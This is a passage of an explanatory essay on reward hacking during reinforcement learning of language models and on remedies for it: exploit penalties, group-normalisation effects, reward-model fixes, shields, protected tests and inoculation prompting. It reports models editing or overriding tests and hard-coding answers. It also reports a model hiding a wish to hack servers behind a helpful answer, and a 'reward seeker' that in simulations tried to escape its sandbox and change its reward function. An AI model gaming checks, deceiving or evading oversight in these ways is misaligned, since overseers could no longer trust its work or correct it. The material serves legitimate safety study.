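A KL penalty leaves the ratio of test edits to honest solutions unchanged, whereas a penalty for the exploit itself lowers it. The coding model starts out solving a hard problem honestly 0.01% of the time and editing the tests 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.1 and no penalty for editing, the best policy edits the tests 87% of the time and solves the problem honestly 9% of the time. If a program detects every edit and deducts 0.75 from the reward for it, the best policy edits the tests 0.4% of the time and solves the problem honestly 69% of the time.

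Penalising detected exploits is attractive mainly because recognising an exploit can be much easier than specifying a good answer. For example, a program can detect that a test file has changed without being able to solve the problem. The penalty also leaves every other way of increasing the reward open during training, unlike stopping early or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

The calculation above assumes that training can make correct answers more likely as easily as it can make test edits more likely. A model can choose to attempt a problem but may not be able to solve it, so the incentive also depends on its chance of success.

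### When honesty pays

Suppose that a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and an exploit always passes. The developer catches a share d of exploits and deducts p from each. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns q on average. An exploit earns 1 − p when caught and 1 otherwise, for an average of

d(1 − p) + (1 − d) = 1 − pd.

Honesty therefore pays when q is greater than 1 − pd. The table gives the chance of success that an honest attempt has to exceed:

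| Penalty | All exploits caught | Half caught |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| p = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| p = 2 | none needed | 0 |

Only the product of p and d matters, so a developer can compensate for a poor detector with a larger penalty, at least if false alarms are ignored.

The formula applies to a model that must choose before knowing whether it can solve the problem, but a model may also try first and cheat only if it fails. Khalifa and colleagues reproduce a response in which the model has to make 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96. It tries several combinations, concludes that none works (although 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 does), and only then overrides the check. With q = 0.4, p = 0.75 and perfect detection, honesty earns 0.4 and exploiting at once earns 0.25, but trying first and exploiting after a failure earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. Once the model has given up on an honest solution,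 exploiting increases its expected reward unless pd is at least 1.

An experiment by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, supports the use of large penalties. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using prompts designed to elicit cheating. A detector gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, and the reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the score times a fixed weight:

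| Penalty weight | Share of passes that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

With a penalty weight of 1 or less, a caught exploit can still earn a higher reward than an honest failure. The threshold is not sharp, because cheating at a weight of 1 fell to zero when training continued to 360 steps instead of 120. The honest passes also overstate the benefit somewhat, because only 16–17% of attempts under the strong penalties were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

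Jiang and colleagues also argue that a detector should look for attempted exploits, whether or not they work. If a model deletes one failing test and another test still fails, a detector trained only on successful exploits learns to classify that answer as honest. The researchers measured how often a detector gives a cheating answer a higher score than an honest answer to the same problem. Detectors trained on successful exploits did so between 13% and 65% of the time when the tests were editable, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kinds of detector trained on attempts did so at least 96% of the time.

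### The cost of false alarms

A detector may also flag a share f of honest attempts. Honesty then earns q − pf, and it pays when

q > 1 − p(d − f).

With p = 0.75, a detection rate of 90% and no false alarms, q has to exceed 0.325 for honest attempts to score higher on average than exploits. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises that threshold to 0.4. If the detector flags honest and dishonest answers equally often, honest attempts never score higher on average, however large the penalty. Large penalties can also push the average score for honest attempts below zero. With p = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a model that solves 35% of problems averages −0.25 per attempt. It would score higher by submitting an empty file, if the detector never flags those, just as the self-driving car scored higher by staying parked.

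Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, make a similar calculation for a 4-billion-parameter model. In their programming environment, passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. They simulated a detector that is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 3:

- An exploit earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
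- An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

In this case, the honest attempt has the higher expected value. At 70% detector accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for the exploit and 0.65 for the honest attempt. Wong and colleagues report that the model's performance after training matched the expected value of hacking. However, the simulated errors were random, and real detectors of similar accuracy did worse.

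They also found that light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all, and they recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more exploits. In the formula, a more sensitive detector helps as long as d rises by more than f. In one of their tests, the model wrote biographies, was rewarded for the number of facts it included, and learned to invent them. Penalties from an ordinary language-model judge made no difference. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, the hacking rate fell by 86 percentage points.

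### When every answer in a group exploits

The break-even calculation compares average rewards, but GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. Suppose that a group of eight contains two honest successes, three honest failures and three exploits, all of them caught:

| Answer | Reward at p = 0.25 | Advantage | Reward at p = 0.75 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.67 |
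| Exploit | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1.26 | 0 | −0.87 |

With the smaller penalty, the exploits still score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. In general, training discourages caught exploits when 1 − p is below the share of the group's honest attempts that succeed, here two out of five. This is the break-even rule with q set to that share.

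If all eight answers exploit, each earns 1 − p, the average is also 1 − p, and every advantage is zero. The penalty then has no effect, whatever its size. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes more generally that GRPO learns only from problems on which the sampled answers earn different rewards.

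This matters more when the exploit is already common. If a model exploits 50% of the time on every problem, only 0.4% of groups of eight consist entirely of exploits. At 85% the figure is 27%, and at 96% it is 72%. A penalty therefore works much better if the developer introduces it before the exploit becomes dominant.

A penalty below 1 has no effect in a group with one caught exploit and seven honest failures. With p = 0.75, the exploit earns 0.25 and the others earn 0. After normalisation, the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the same as with no penalty. *Shop-R1* (2025) proves that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. When a group contains only two levels of reward, only their order matters, so the penalty has to exceed 1 to discourage the exploit. Hard problems tend to produce such groups, which may partly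 explain why Jiang and colleagues needed large weights.

Easier problems help for the same reason. If the other seven answers all solve the problem legitimately, an undetected exploit gets the same reward as they do, so its advantage is zero. Wong and colleagues compared a training set on which the model initially solved 20% of the problems with one on which it solved 49%. Without a detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the harder set and in 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

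Normalisation can magnify the penalty from a false alarm, as it did the tiny length penalty in the LACONIC experiment. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for minor reward terms in general. If the detector wrongly flags one of eight correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, even if the penalty is only 0.01. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight correct answers contain at least one false alarm. Random mistakes mostly average out, but a detector that regularly flags a harmless habit will train the model out of it.

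### Countdown-Code and its remedies

Khalifa and colleagues used their Countdown-Code puzzles to study where exploits come from and how to stop them. In these puzzles the model can edit both the problem file and the check, so it can earn the proxy reward without solving the original puzzle.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate answers from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 answers and, as is common, kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Because the check was the proxy, exploits passed too. In about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated without being told to.

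This small share had a large effect. Khalifa and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to hack when reinforcement learning started from the ordinary released models. After training on the o4-mini examples, several others did too, some within 100 steps. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking on 96.3% of puzzles. Its true reward fell as hacking spread, so the exploit replaced honest solutions it could previously find. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, hardly hacked.

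To separate the effect of the share of exploits from that of the amount of data, they also trained three smaller models on sets of exactly 2,000 examples. When exploits made up 5% of the set, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 50%.

They then compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. The flat penalties reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 1 − p. The mild warning was an instruction not to modify the test file or its checking function. The strict warning added capital letters, a ban on any trick for getting round the check, and a statement that attempts would invalidate the solution. For inoculation prompting, they instead told the model about the loophole during training and dropped that instruction afterwards. The last remedy was to remove the exploits from the o4-mini examples before training.

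| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20%, sooner with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Levelled off near 0.4 |
| Strict warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Nearly 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
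| Filtered examples | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

The strict warning shows that a low hacking rate is not enough to judge a remedy, since a model that solves nothing can also have one. The penalties did better because honest solutions kept earning the full reward. The ranking of the penalties also fits the break-even rule. If the model can learn to solve about 78% of the puzzles, a penalty of 0.25 gives honest solving an advantage of three points, while a penalty of 0.75 gives it an advantage of 53.

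Filtering did best, but it can only prevent exploits that models learn from the examples. Two of the eight models learned to hack without seeing any exploits. Filtering also requires a reliable check of the true reward, but the developer runs it only once, on a fixed set of examples. A penalty requires a detector throughout training. Detection is simple in Countdown-Code because every exploit changes one of the two files in a way that a program can find by comparing the file with the original. The penalty results depend on catching every exploit, and would be worse with a detector that missed some. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where it is feasible and penalties otherwise.

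The effects extended beyond the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language-model judge flagged solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after training on the puzzles. It was 15% when that training included the largest penalty. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, the penalty reduced the share from 14% to 3%.

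On the puzzles the model had learned to override the check, whereas on HumanEval it wrote fixed answers into its code. Penalising the overrides also reduced the fixed answers, which nobody had penalised. This is evidence against the idea that a penalty merely moves exploitation elsewhere. But 15% is still five times the original rate, and the judge was imperfect. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial.

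### Penalties written during training

A developer can compare files only if the exploit changes one. In counselling or fiction there is no such check, and the developer may not know in advance what a reward model will overrate. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize, which looks for these exploits as they appear:

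1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, their reward-model scores, and whether each scored above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring responses and describes them as possible penalties. A habit has to appear in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A further check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
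4. A smaller model judges every response against the whole list. Each penalty that applies deducts 0.5 from the reward model's score.
5. When no response in a step triggers a penalty, Dynalize retires it.

The larger model runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. Judging each response still takes extra compute.

Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For clinical counselling, they used private conversations and a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. For creative writing, they used public prompts and an open reward model. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, on a scale from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing:

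| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Writing: best | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. Stopping early would have avoided the fall, but Dynalize both postponed it and reached a higher peak, with a lower reward-model score than ordinary training. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmarks, so the grades could have favoured its own preferences. But two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found improvements at least as large.

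Some of the habits were very specific. Under ordinary training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize it grew too, until a penalty explicitly covered it, and then fell. In creative writing, nearly every story from the model trained without penalties eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Other penalties covered asking several questions at once, explaining a technique at length when nobody had asked, and padding a story with a long sentimental ending. At the end of ordinary training, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had penalised at some point in its run. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

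Starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only because most replies do it. The judge assesses each conversation separately and penalises every instance, so a fixed penalty could make a harmless word rarer than it is in ordinary speech. Limiting the share of replies that contain the habit, with an adaptive penalty weight, would match the aim better, but each habit would need a suitable limit.

The gains in counselling were also uneven. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the benchmark score for natural communication without formulaic phrases rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the score for clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The improvement was thus mostly in style, which the reward model had damaged most.

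An alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues paired good counselling responses from training that triggered no penalty with others that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Most of the penalties Dynalize found in this run were new.

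Here the policy found other faults to exploit after the known ones were corrected, so one round of retraining was not enough. Dynalize has the same weakness in principle, since a habit has to appear in several responses before anyone can penalise it, but it repeats the search throughout training. Searching early also matters because of the group effect. If 99% of stories already contain "galactic", about 85% of groups of 16 consist entirely of such stories, and a penalty on the word cancels out within each of those groups.

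### Subtracting an exploit or capping it

Dynalize adds a charge for each bad habit to a reward model that it leaves unchanged. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find the part of the reward that encourages exploits, after training has finished. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Train a network to pick the trained model's response from a set that also contains four from the original. Its scores estimate the reward that training must have been pursuing.
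2. Break each score into contributions from separate features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a complicated internal state as a combination of a few recognisable patterns.
3. Take 100 to 500 known exploits and find the features that contribute unusually much to their scores. Examples include needless caveats, restating the question and stock phrases for refusing a request.
4. Add up the contributions of those features to get a hacking component, H. The rest is the clean component, C. Train the model again with a reward that treats the two differently.

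Suppose that a padded answer has C = 3 and H = 2, while a concise one has C = 4 and H = 0. The original reward, C + H, gives the padded answer 5 and the concise one 4. Removing H from the reward gives them 3 and 4, so the concise answer now scores higher. Subtracting H with a weight of 1 widens the gap, giving them 1 and 4. This subtraction is a fixed penalty, and the developer has to choose its weight.

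The alternative is to maximise C while an adaptive multiplier keeps the average of H below a limit, usually 10–20% of its original level. Beigi and colleagues tested these versions in three settings: one with a known true reward, one where the original model wrote needlessly long answers, and one where it refused too many harmless requests.

| Training | True reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
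|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| H left out | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| H subtracted | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| H capped by a multiplier | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

Subtracting H and capping it gave nearly the same results, and both did better than ignoring it. Beigi and colleagues give no error margins for this comparison, so the small differences between subtracting and capping aren't evidence that either is better. The argument for capping is that a limit may be easier to choose than a weight. They also claim that capping guarantees the hacking component will be below the limit once training converges, but neural-network training may not converge to a feasible point, as earlier examples showed.

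Identifying the exploit seems to matter more here than how the developer penalises it. The method's main limitation is that it needs labelled examples of the exploit, so it would miss a kind that nobody had recognised. Dynalize doesn't need labelled examples, but its proposing model still has to detect the pattern.

### Penalising words and penalising outcomes

The main objection to all such penalties is that training may teach a model to hide the exploit instead of abandoning it. Wong and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that, under strong pressure on its stated reasoning, a model can keep using the exploit but stop revealing it in that reasoning.

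One response is to penalise outcomes that a program can check, which depend less on what the model says. Comparing the test files before and after a change gives the same result however the model explains the change. In Countdown-Code, comparing both files in this way covers every exploit, and the penalty reduced cheating without lowering the true reward.

Few tasks offer such complete coverage. The hard-coded answers that models wrote for HumanEval leave the test files untouched, so a developer would need hidden tests to expose them. Failing a hidden test doesn't show whether the cause was a deliberate shortcut or an ordinary bug, and Khalifa and colleagues give examples of genuine attempts that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. Withholding the reward is reasonable in either case, since the code doesn't work, but an extra penalty for cheating would also punish honest mistakes.

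## Removing the opportunity or changing what is taught

A penalty works only on exploits that somebody detects, and a policy may still use a penalised exploit if the reward is high enough. Developers can instead try to make violations impossible. They can also try to change what the model learns from any exploits that still occur.

### Masks and shields

The simplest way to rule out an action is masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If a driving policy accelerates 50% of the time, holds its speed 30% of the time and brakes 20% of the time, then with acceleration masked it holds its speed 60% of the time and brakes 40% of the time. A penalty would change the policy only after it had accelerated and been penalized.

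Masking requires a list of forbidden actions for every state, and a dangerous action may look harmless at the time. Suppose a car can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second at the start of each second. It is 10 metres from a cliff and moving at 4 metres per second. If it speeds up to 5, it will be 5 metres from the edge a second later, but will need at least 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres to stop. If it holds its speed at 4, it will be 6 metres from the edge and can stop in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. The mask therefore has to forbid accelerating in the first second, although the car wouldn't go over the edge until the third.

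Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, work out such restrictions automatically. Their method produces a program called a shield:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds".
2. The designer also supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action.
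3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does.
4. During training and afterwards, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within those states.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to masking, or it can let the agent choose first and replace the choice only if it is unsafe. Both versions enforce the rule from the first step of training, whereas a multiplier rises only after violations.

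Shields also make rules easier to change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that when a rule is part of the reward, changing the rule means training a new policy. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so the designer can replace the shield without retraining the policy.

The main drawback of a shield is that it requires knowledge of the environment in advance. The model of the environment can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it has to include everything relevant that might really happen. If the model covers only dry roads, the car may still go over the cliff on ice. If it allows for ice everywhere, the car is safe but slow.

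The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues handle only rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. They can enforce "never cross the edge" but not "finish the race eventually", because a boat circling a lagoon could still finish later. If a shield replaces unsafe choices without lowering the reward, the agent isn't discouraged from making them, so the developer has to keep the shield after training.

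Nobody can write a complete model of the internet for a language-model agent, so developers rely on less certain barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic concluded that it should not have depended on a single layer of defence. It added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a shield, the classifier checks each action, but it can make mistakes and comes with no proof of safety.

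### Projection onto the feasible set

Projection moves an infeasible solution to the nearest feasible one. When minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves x from 1 to 0.8, and projection moves it back to 1. The answer is exact, and the designer has no penalty weight to choose. Projection can just as easily enforce the requirement that half of a network's connections be zero, by setting the half with the smallest weights in magnitude to zero.

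To project onto the feasible set, the designer needs a description of the set that makes the nearest point easy to find. No such description exists for the constraint "at most 1% of drives end in a collision", because nobody knows which network parameters satisfy it.

Projection can also leave the search stuck when the feasible set has gaps. In the earlier example of minimising (x − 5)² with feasible values from 0 to 1 and from 4.5 to 6, a step of 0.1 times the slope moves x from 1 to 1.8. The nearest feasible point is 1 again, so the search never reaches the better range. A method that allows some infeasible solutions, such as stochastic ranking, could cross the gap.

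### Tests out of reach

For a coding model, the simplest protection is to undo any changes it makes to the tests before grading its work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this in a control set of ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the training program restores both the tests and their configuration, which can determine which tests run. Editing either one doesn't increase the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to do it.

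This doesn't stop a model from exploiting tests that it leaves unchanged. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution doesn't pass. A model can still pass by writing the expected outputs into its code or by ending the program before any test runs. Hiding the tests would block the first exploit, but to block the second, the grader has to confirm that the tests ran. *Shallow Beliefs* also trains models that don't cheat, using a version of the problems in which all the known exploits are blocked.

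To protect the tests, developers have to know the ways around them, and they don't always. ITmedia reports that in February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training of Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month to review them. More than 10% of the environments in use had exploits, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar problems.

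### What a model learns from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that exploits can have effects well beyond bad code, so tolerating even a few may be risky. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit its tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point in training, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research.

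The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that, when asked about its goals, reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to help people. Nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first example, from earlier in 2025, a model trained to write insecure code started giving dangerous advice and suggesting theft as a way to make money.

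The effect doesn't always appear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic study with open models and found some of the wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found none in tests taken from the Anthropic study, but its models had rarely managed to cheat during training, so they had little to generalise from.

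### The reward seeker

Anthropic's August 2026 statement introduced a second experiment, which used exploits that had occurred by accident in real training. According to ITmedia, the researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the real environments that they knew or judged to be exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, and change its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparable.

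According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved as well as the ordinary Claude Opus on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

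This is much narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Their model became broadly malicious, whereas the reward seeker seems to have learned to do almost anything for a good grade. The two experiments used different starting models and environments, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. Apollo Research, in work with OpenAI, also found that reinforcement learning can make models increasingly seek reward during training, even against their developers' intentions.

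The narrower result is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but less so about agents whose work is checked automatically at the end. A safety test with no mention of grading would have missed the problem. Anthropic concludes only that a substantial amount of reward hacking in training may teach a model to take long series of harmful actions to complete a task, and that misalignment has other causes too.

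### Good behaviour in chat only

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair their misaligned model with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

A likely reason is that the feedback covered only conversations. A model that is helpful in chat but sabotages code would get the same reward in this training as one that behaves well everywhere, so the training favours the second only if good behaviour in chat happens to carry over. The result is also harder to notice than the original problem, because most people test a model by talking to it.

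Another passage of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that did work in the Anthropic study:

- Preventing the exploits deals with the cause, but requires the developer to find them first.
- More diverse safety training covers more of the situations in which the model will work. The developer doesn't need to know about the exploits, but has to anticipate where the misbehaviour might appear.
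- Inoculation prompting leaves the exploits in place but permits them during training.

The third remedy worked even though the model still learned to cheat. According to The Decoder, prompts that encouraged hacking led to the least misalignment, while strict warnings led to far more. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompts in training Claude, as a backstop for exploits it hasn't detected.

### Why permission might help

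The proposed explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating when its instructions forbid it reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. If the instructions permit cheating, the model is following them when it cheats, so the reward would not reinforce disobedience.

An analogy with evidence makes this clearer. Suppose a model could turn out to be either an obedient assistant or a rule-breaker, and the chance that it is a rule-breaker starts at 1%. A rule-breaker cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions are. An obedient assistant cheats 1% of the time when the prompt forbids it, 10% when the prompt doesn't mention it, and 90% when the prompt asks for it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model we have seen cheating is a rule-breaker:

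| Instruction | After one exploit | After two exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating forbidden | 48% | 99% |
| No mention | 8% | 45% |
| Cheating requested | 1% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. But if training favours the character that best explains the rewarded behaviour, a warning the model disobeys is worse than no warning.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that range from encouraging reward hacking to condemning it. The most permissive asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help the researchers understand their environments. A second makes passing the grading script the only goal, with the task description "serving merely as a guide". A neutral prompt only describes the exploits, and a fourth forbids them. The harshest adds that only "dangerously misaligned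 AIs" would use egregious exploits. If a model is rewarded for exploiting a test under that last prompt, training reinforces behavior that the prompt described as a sign of misalignment.

Warnings can still help when the model follows them. In Countdown-Code, they reduced cheating, though the strict warning also stopped the model from solving puzzles. The danger is that the model keeps finding rewarded exploits despite the warning.

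A second explanation, which doesn't involve character, is that permission to cheat makes cheating more likely before any training, so the model has less to learn from examples of it. When a model learns to imitate a response, each training step raises that response's score roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would cheat 10% of the time without permission and 90% with it, the step is nine times smaller with permission.

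### Four tests of inoculation

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the technique in a simpler setting, where a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. In their training prompts, they requested the bad behaviour instead of merely permitting it. Daniel Tan and colleagues had the same idea at the same time and described it in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

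In the first experiment, every training example was a program that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the one visible test. The prompts asked for this, for example, "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Wichers and colleagues counted how many of the trained model's programs also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It probably learned the format and syntax of the answers without the habit of cheating.

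The other three tests used different kinds of bad lesson:

| Lesson in the examples | Request added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambience are positive | Rate reviews about ambience higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| The user's answer to a maths problem is always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Most such prompts reduced agreement with wrong answers |
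| Persuasive replies are also abusive | Write a mean reply | Four of five prompts reduced abuse |

Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Asking for good behaviour only at test time generally helped less than inoculation.

Both explanations predict that a prompt will work better the more it makes the untrained model misbehave. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. The fifth case, the model in the coding test, doesn't fit. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, probably because it hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but inoculation worked anyway. It may have learned during training to connect the request with the fixed answers, so it didn't produce them when the request was missing.

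### What it costs

Wichers and colleagues found that models given permission to cheat during training still learned the task, with only small losses in performance. Most of the prompts that worked in the maths test slightly reduced accuracy on the training task but raised it on a related one. When they applied inoculation to examples without bad behaviour, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, though the model trained on the Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

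Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model produces its own examples. In Countdown-Code, permission to cheat left the model with little practice at solving puzzles honestly. Wichers and colleagues suggest having the model write its answers under the ordinary prompt and adding the permission only when the developer updates the model on those answers. The model would then practise honest solutions, while any exploits among its answers would appear in training as requested behaviour.

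There are several other limits:

- The developer has to know the bad behaviour well enough to describe it. This is less demanding than detecting every instance, but it rules out exploits that nobody has thought of.
- Small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the maths test, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.
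- In early experiments, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, perhaps because the model stopped understanding the prompt as it had at first.
- The model may become easier to misuse. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when someone asked it to. One of the two also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions.

### Removed or only conditional?

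A deeper objection is that inoculation may leave the bad behaviour in place and attach it to certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models whose training on insecure code included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Tan and colleagues had found that training with this instruction reduced emergent misalignment in standard tests. But the models in the 2026 study still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones.

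This is good evidence that standard tests can overstate the benefit, but it may not apply equally to the prompts Anthropic recommends. Telling a model that it is evil links the bad code to an evil character, which other prompts might bring back. Anthropic's prompts instead permit the model to exploit a test, which gives it an innocent reason for doing so. This argument fits the theory about character, but a developer would have to test it under many prompts before relying on it.

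*Shallow Beliefs* challenges the theory more directly. If the problem is that the model regards cheating as a sign of bad character, changing that opinion should help. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, then on the exploitable programming problems. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model may have learned to repeat the documents' claims without applying them to its own behaviour, as the paper's title suggests. Or inoculation may depend on having the instruction in the prompt when the model cheats. In either case, a developer can't replace the prompt with a general lesson that cheating is fine.

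### Keeping the lesson in a removable part

Gradient routing directs the training updates from known exploits into a particular part of the network, which the developer later removes or switches off. The developer hopes the model will also store similar exploits there, including some that nobody flagged.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this with a model of 135 million parameters in six toy environments, each with a monitor that recognised only some of the exploits. The researchers did not adjust the environments to favour their own method, but they did adjust them so that a penalty failed to suppress the exploits the monitor missed. In the addition environment, the method's results depended on which exploits the monitor could recognise. When the researchers swapped the recognised and unrecognised kinds, the trained model cheated about 60%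 of the time.

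## When the measure of violation is wrong or the optimiser is stronger

Penalties and limits both need a measure of violation, and training may lead to behaviour that the measure scores incorrectly. A measure that works for today's models may still fail when a stronger model searches harder for errors in it. Much of the disagreement over remedies is about how serious these two problems are.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

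Skalse and colleagues asked when training can raise a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. Take two rewards with expected returns J₁ and J₂. They are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

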